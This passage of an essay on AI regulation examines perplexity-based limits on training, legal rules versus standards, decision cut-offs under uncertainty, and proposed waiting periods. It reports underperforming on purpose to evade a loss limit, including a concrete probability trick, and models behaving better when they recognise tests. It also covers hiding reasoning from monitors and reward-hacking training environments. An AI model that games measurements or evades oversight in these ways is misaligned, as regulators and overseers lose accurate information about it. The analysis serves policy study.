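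Pachocki had conceded much of this. He wrote that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity, and he wanted limits to use other measurements too. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against a limit based on loss alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. But they also show that his limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

### How much progress would a limit stop?

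Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tried to measure the size of this gap with 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He fitted a simple equation:

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The term c is the number of points a year that models gain when loss stays the same. Its estimated value is 6.9, with a 95 per cent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models had been gaining 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 per cent of their progress would have continued without any improvement in loss. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

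He warns that this might not hold for the leading companies' models. His data also come from a period with no limit. Companies that reached a limit would move their pretraining money into later stages, so more than half of the progress might continue. Less than half might continue if reinforcement learning adds less and less to a pretrained model that never improves. Still, progress at half the current speed would give people who work on monitoring about twice as long to prepare for each advance.

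### Doing badly on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is an application of Goodhart's law. Companies normally want a low loss, but a company close to a limit would want a high one, and it could get one without making its product worse. Kaplan's examples, as reported by 机器之心, include changing how the learning rate is reduced at the end of training, training partly towards another objective, and leaving the test text in a different format from the training text. This could happen without deliberate cheating, since a company that no longer gained from a low loss could stop trying to reduce it.

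Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. A milder version would be enough to get round a limit. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 starts giving one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of 50 per cent. Its loss rises by 0.13, to 0.89, which makes it look weaker than GPT-4.5.

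An inspector who examined the individual predictions would spot a trick that crude, but might miss a slightly odd training schedule. A score on finished work is harder to lower without anyone noticing. As Kaplan points out, a company that wanted a lower capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

### Could the limit make things worse?

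Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong behavior, heavy training will make the model better at that behavior. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes some recent incidents partly to flawed environments.

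Kaplan also has some evidence that stronger pretraining reduces misaligned behaviour. Four recent Claude models went through later training in the same batch, and Anthropic scored each for misaligned behaviour in automated tests, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which might be why it behaved well.

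OpenAI worries more about the opposite risk. It has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would then see less of what it is doing. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. But he predicts that the AI systems that do the monitoring will improve along with pretraining. He may be right, but neither company has published figures that would settle which risk is greater.

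### Why can't anyone compare 0.761 with 0.237?

OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and Anthropic's, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. Each company tested its model on its own code, so the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic's model is three times as good. Any model will predict very repetitive code better than code full of unusual names.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the negative logarithms for one line of code add up to 12. If one company's *tokenizer*, the program that splits up the text, divides the line into 15 tokens and another's divides it into 12, the averages per token are 0.80 and 1.00, although both models predicted the line equally well. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), says this may affect OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and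 GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it.

The tokenizer problem is easy to solve by dividing by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Ivanov used a measure of this kind. A common set of test text would deal with the other difference, and researchers have built such sets before. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) draws on 546 domains, because a single body of text mixes kinds of language, some of which a model may predict much better than others.

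The companies would still have to agree on what to include in the common set. If it were mostly code, a company that specialises in code would reach the limit before a rival whose model was just as capable overall. A company that knew what was in the set could also delay reaching the limit by leaving similar text out of its training data, so someone independent would have to keep the set secret and run the test. A common set also would not account for reinforcement learning, because the test would still come before it.

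### Is the bend in the curve real?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. OpenAI's test consists of code, and developers have put more and more code into training, so loss on the test could fall steeply in 2026 even if the models' general ability to predict text improved much less. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small.

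Ivanov's results are some evidence against this. He tested his 19 models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three sets of results agreed closely. But his models come from other developers, and the agreement between these results doesn't prove that OpenAI's test is sound.

Anthropic's curve also gets steeper, though by less. Its loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.054 in the next 21 months if we count an unreleased model. Anthropic also measured loss on its own code, so Ord's doubt applies to both companies. METR found no comparable speed-up in OpenAI's capability index scores, according to 机器之心. Either the sevenfold figure overstates the change, or a given improvement in loss now adds less ability than it used to. Both would make it harder to set limits at equal steps in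 loss.

### Better than counting operations?

Most people who welcomed the proposal didn't regard perplexity as a complete measure. One METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, wasn't sure perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, it will be further below a compute threshold even though the model's loss hasn't changed.

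Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish supplied strong evidence for this view on the same day that Kaplan criticised the proposal. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. California's and New York's laws apply only above that figure. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding it in any single training run, and he considers loss a much better guide to ability than compute.

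Compute still has advantages, since outsiders can estimate it and a developer can calculate it before training. Only the developer can measure an unreleased model's loss, and a developer trying a new method can forecast that loss only roughly.

### How far is the number from the danger?

Pachocki's measure is unusually exact as an operational definition. A limit of 0.70 would bar OpenAI from training a model that gave the next token in a particular set of OpenAI's own code a typical probability of more than about 50 per cent. Two engineers with the same model and the same text should get the same answer, but they could not be expected to agree on whether the model is "human-level".

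The limit is meant to prevent models that people can't understand or control, and AI research that speeds up with nobody supervising it. Low prediction error on code is a sign of that danger only if good prediction indicates general ability, the ability survives or grows in later training, and it includes something dangerous that safeguards don't stop. Kaplan's model pairs show that the second condition can fail badly. OpenAI's finding about reasoning that models don't write down is the best direct link between loss and the danger, because there a lower loss itself makes monitoring harder. But a company worried about that could test how much a model can do without written reasoning, which would be a more direct measure of the danger than loss.

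Kaplan's alternative is to keep loss as an early warning and add three other kinds of measurement:

- a capability index, taken after all training is finished
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people are still involved

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of research and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the models' performance. These are closer to the target but harder to measure. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, varied widely. Even the index comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public version.

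Loss is therefore better suited to deciding when a company must stop and run these other tests than to deciding what it may build. Kaplan would combine the measurements with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. A false alarm would then delay a company by that number of days, and a delay is easier to justify with a rough indicator than a ban is.

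Pachocki's limits also need a second threshold, because a company that stops at a limit has to know when it may continue. His condition for continuing is a milestone in understanding and monitoring, which has no agreed test yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators could rerun the loss test and check the figure. It would be much harder for them to judge whether a company understands its models well enough to continue, and the company would have a strong incentive to say that it does.

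## How can a threshold be measurable and still track what it is for?

Pachocki's proposal pairs an exact limit on loss with a vague condition for moving past it. Lawyers drafting a law choose between exact *rules*, such as a speed limit of 60 km/h, and vague *standards*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when a law gets its content. Legislators settle a rule's content before anyone acts, while courts supply much of a standard's content afterwards. A licence requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is almost a pure rule, but one for "general intelligence" is almost a pure standard, because developers would learn what it meant only when an official or judge applied it to a model they had already built.

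Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule is usually more expensive to write, because legislators need the research first. A standard is more expensive to apply, because the people it covers need advice on how it will be interpreted. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 per model to apply, and a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million per model to apply. The standard is cheaper for up to nine models, and the rule is cheaper for ten or more.

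Police check huge numbers of drivers, so a numerical limit soon saves more than it cost to write. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a compute threshold may need rewriting before it has applied to many of them. Both facts favour a standard. But Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will care more about knowing what the law requires than about legal fees.

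He separates the timing of a law from its level of detail, since a rule can have twenty conditions and a standard can be a single word. Some complaints that rules are over- or underinclusive are really about rules being too simple, and legislators can respond by adding conditions instead of using a vague term.

Added detail can't remove every doubt, though. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term *open texture* to describe how general words have clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. He thought drafters often don't know what they want in the doubtful cases. If they didn't have toy cars in mind, they haven't weighed the children's fun against other people's peace and quiet.

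Even a threshold of 10²⁵ operations has doubtful cases. If one model writes training examples for another, someone must decide whether the operations used to write them count toward the second model's total. But most models fall well above or well below the line. With "general intelligence", the doubtful cases include today's leading models, which are the ones a law would address. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so a judge might not read "advanced AI" as experts do.

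### Screening first, examining later

Legislators can use a rule, such as a compute threshold, to select models for examination and then a standard to judge them. But the system misses any dangerous model that either stage misses. If the rule catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and experts applying the standard recognise 90 per cent of those, the system catches 85.5 per cent.

A *rebuttable presumption*, like the one in the EU's AI Act, requires the developer, which usually has the best evidence, to show that a model above the threshold doesn't belong there. This can correct false alarms but not misses, because a company has little reason to report that its model below the threshold belongs above it. A regulator therefore also needs the power to designate models itself, as the European Commission can, and enough staff to answer a large company's lawyers.

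A threshold could also use several indicators, any one of which would trigger the duty. Suppose each of three indicators misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe ones. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only 2.7 per cent of dangerous models (0.3³), but at least one will give a false alarm for 27 per cent of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). A company that wants to avoid the duty would also have to keep all three readings low.

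The errors will often be related, since a model that deliberately does badly on one test may do badly on all of them. It is therefore better to combine indicators that fail for different reasons, such as compute, test results and research spending. Legislators also need to be careful about requiring two conditions at once, as California does by applying its fullest duties only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. If each of two conditions missed 30 per cent of the dangerous cases, and their errors were unrelated, requiring both would miss 51 per cent.

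### Who changes the number, and who applies it?

Legislators know least about a new technology when they first define it. Setting a fixed date to revise a threshold makes them use what they have learned since, much as physicists used imperfect thermometers to build better ones. It also protects against the number becoming outdated through neglect.

Revisions can still come too late or change too little. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the American export controls on computers were revised six times but still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. AI may advance faster. At the pace METR reported in November, a threshold based on the length of tasks AI can complete would be badly out of date by its first annual review.

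Each review also gives companies a chance to lobby for a higher number. Legislators could weaken the incentive to lobby by making the threshold fall automatically if they fail to agree on a new one.

An independent decider protects against a different problem, companies judging their own systems. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. A definition proposed by a company with a stake in it is less suitable as a public standard, though that doesn't make it wrong.

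Independent assessors still need a definition, as OpenAI and Microsoft's expert panel would have. The people who understand a frontier model best usually work for its developer, so outside assessors also depend on what the company shows them.

### What if the developer has to show that a model is safe?

Regulators require drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. A law could similarly forbid a developer to deploy a powerful model until outside auditors had accepted a safety case for it. If the tests were poor or the results unclear, the developer would have to wait, rather than being free to deploy because no one had shown the model to be dangerous.

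Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that this approach would work badly at present. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, whereas drug companies have an accepted kind of evidence in the clinical trial. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, and dangerous models would end up approved.

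Westover also thinks blocking deployment comes too late. Thieves could steal a model, or the methods for making it, before its developer asked to deploy it. Stopping at the last moment would leave little time to reach an international agreement. Developers might also avoid tests in which a model could behave badly, because the results would count against them.

Westover also worries that the system might hold models back for too long. Both this and the opposite problem, auditors approving too much, could come from the lack of an agreed standard of proof. Without one, a strict auditor might never approve a model and a lenient one might always do so.

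Westover's preferred alternatives don't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. One is a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research, and another is a cap on the computing power that companies devote to such research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, then moves most of that share to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

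The totals are easy to audit, but someone would have to sort the experiments into those that make models more capable and those that don't. Work on a better way to make a model follow instructions might fit either group, and a company would prefer the label that left it more room under the cap.

### How sure does a regulator need to be?

All these designs involve acting on uncertain evidence. How much certainty to demand depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the regulator acts, the expected cost of error is (1 − p)F, because acting is a mistake only if the model is safe. If the regulator does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Acting is better when:

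pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the regulator should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, the regulator should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10 per cent, or 1 ÷ (1 + 9). Criminal law treats the false alarm as the worse error. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91 per cent sure (10 ÷ 11).

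If a miss is treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10 per cent chance is enough to act on. Florida's old IQ rule would then have let a prisoner who scored 71 present his other evidence, because there was about a 23 per cent chance that his true score was 70 or less. A company's promise to act when it "cannot rule out" a danger also needs a stated probability, since nobody can rule out a chance of one in a million. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research applies only if the company determines that it has been met. If that means "more likely than not", Anthropic is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm, which is surprising for a danger it considers potentially catastrophic.

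The cut-off changes how accurate a test has to be. Suppose that half of the models a regulator tests are dangerous, and that the test passes 90 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 100 safe and 100 dangerous models, 90 safe ones will pass. If the regulator wants fewer than 10 per cent of the models that pass to be dangerous, fewer than 10 dangerous models can pass, so the test must catch more than 90 per cent of them. If passing a dangerous model and failing a safe one were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50 per cent, and a test barely better than chance would be enough because it would only have to catch more than 10 per cent of dangerous models.

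False alarms matter more when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that only 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous. A test that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others will flag 108 models, 99 of them safe. A flagged model has only about an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is below the 10 per cent cut-off, so the regulator shouldn't restrict it on this evidence alone.

The regulator could still do something less drastic, such as testing the model again. If missing a dangerous model does 99 units of harm, and a needless audit does 1, a needless delay 11 and a needless ban 99, then an audit is worth ordering at a 1 per cent chance of danger, a delay at 10 per cent, and a ban only at 50 per cent. A law that provides for several responses therefore needs several cut-offs, even if they all use the same indicator.

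The formula assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If a safeguard would prevent only half of it, acting saves 4.5 instead of 9, and the cut-off rises from 10 to 18 per cent (1 ÷ 5.5). It also assumes that somebody can estimate p. For a disaster that has never happened, experts' estimates of p can differ by far too much for the formula to be useful.

### What the formula leaves to politics

Legislators cannot calculate how to weigh a delayed medicine against a small chance of an epidemic, or whether a loss to shareholders should count as much as the same loss to patients. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Katja Grace, 2026) calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. Grace would therefore set the threshold very low. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing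 that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Wolajacy expects a pause to frighten investors and end the boom that pays for AI research, and thinks it would be hard to restart. Grace sees little risk of a very long stop, because people won't forget about a technology that could be so useful. A false alarm would delay AI by some years if Grace is right, but could prevent most of what AI might ever achieve if wolajacy is right. Evidence about how other industries recovered after a long interruption would help narrow the disagreement, but wouldn't settle how much risk people should accept.

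### Amodei's evaluators and waiting period

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would depend less on any single number (Amodei, 2026). It would be based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier AI development. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

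Evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares them to bank supervisors. An evaluator with this access might notice that testers had left out a useful tool, or that staff had stopped reading a monitoring system's warnings, even if no threshold covered either problem. But noticing a problem isn't enough. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

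The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. During that time, companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei's reason is that the point where using AI to improve AI becomes dangerous is hard to define. AI already helps in mundane ways, such as writing code that filters data, while a future model might build its successor without any human involvement. A delay lets a regulator slow the whole process without deciding where between the two the danger begins.

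A regulator would still have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities". To catch a series of small improvements, the law would also need a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 AI models used in Anthropic's weapons threshold. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety and security work, so somebody must also decide which work qualifies.

The main objection from people who want AI to slow down is that the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by just 37 days, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both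 estimates use a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland works with, so they aren't independent evidence. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain "even an extra year or two". Evaluators could still use the wait to test the new model, which would be useful even if the total delay was small.

Lifland supports the embedded evaluators and the power to block models, but expects bitter arguments over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. Others object to the whole plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks's complaint that the plan imposes fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. According to Parekh's summary,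 the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would address much of Sacks's complaint if the law defined "frontier" narrowly and kept the definition up to date.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei agreed in a November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and would give final decisions to government. Karpf's concern still applies to drafting thresholds, because a company that suggests the wording knows where its own models will fall.

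Amodei would also keep existing liability law, so that a company could obey every AI rule and still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. This combines a rule with a standard, so a developer that trained a model just below a threshold would avoid the rule but still be held to the standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital, but thinks it isn't enough alone because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. The threat of paying damages does little to deter a company from a risk so large that it could never pay for the harm.

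Amodei's last principle brings back the original difficulty. "Pacing" is now a popular word, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what it means in practice. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI systems above "a specified capability level" are developed, which still requires someone to specify the level.

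### Should laws stop using the word "AGI"?

Some researchers would drop the term "AGI". In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over many years, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). In the essay's subtitle on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they deny that any capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, a law that takes effect when AGI arrives would not coincide with a sudden change in AI's effects.

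Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal and name specific goals instead. They think the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides value judgements about which abilities matter. Their paper is about research, but AI companies already do something similar when they set thresholds for particular dangers, and legislators could too.

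The best argument against relying on a list of specific dangers is that it covers only those somebody has thought of. Very capable people can do harm in ways nobody predicted, and so could a very capable machine. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as VandeHei and Allen quote them. They worry about how far a system's general ability exceeds ours, whatever it uses that ability for.

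A recent discovery gives this argument some support. Anthropic disclosed in November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it wouldn't meet a threshold based on whether a model can break into well-defended systems. It still alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

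Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's effects come slowly is more convincing for jobs than for dangers inside AI companies. A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that this effect is already large. But the acceleration built up over about a year and didn't begin with any single model, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is no milestone to watch for.

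The possibility of unforeseen dangers is a good reason to measure general ability, but a law can do that without using the word "AGI". Legislators could use a broad capability index to decide which models experts examine, and give those experts the power to act on dangers that aren't on any list. Japan's law on dangerous driving similarly pairs a number with vaguer wording.

Dropping the term "AGI" from laws won't stop companies from using it. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, and that such an announcement could affect share prices and research budgets. A government may therefore need a way to challenge a company's announcement, even if none of its rules depend on the term.
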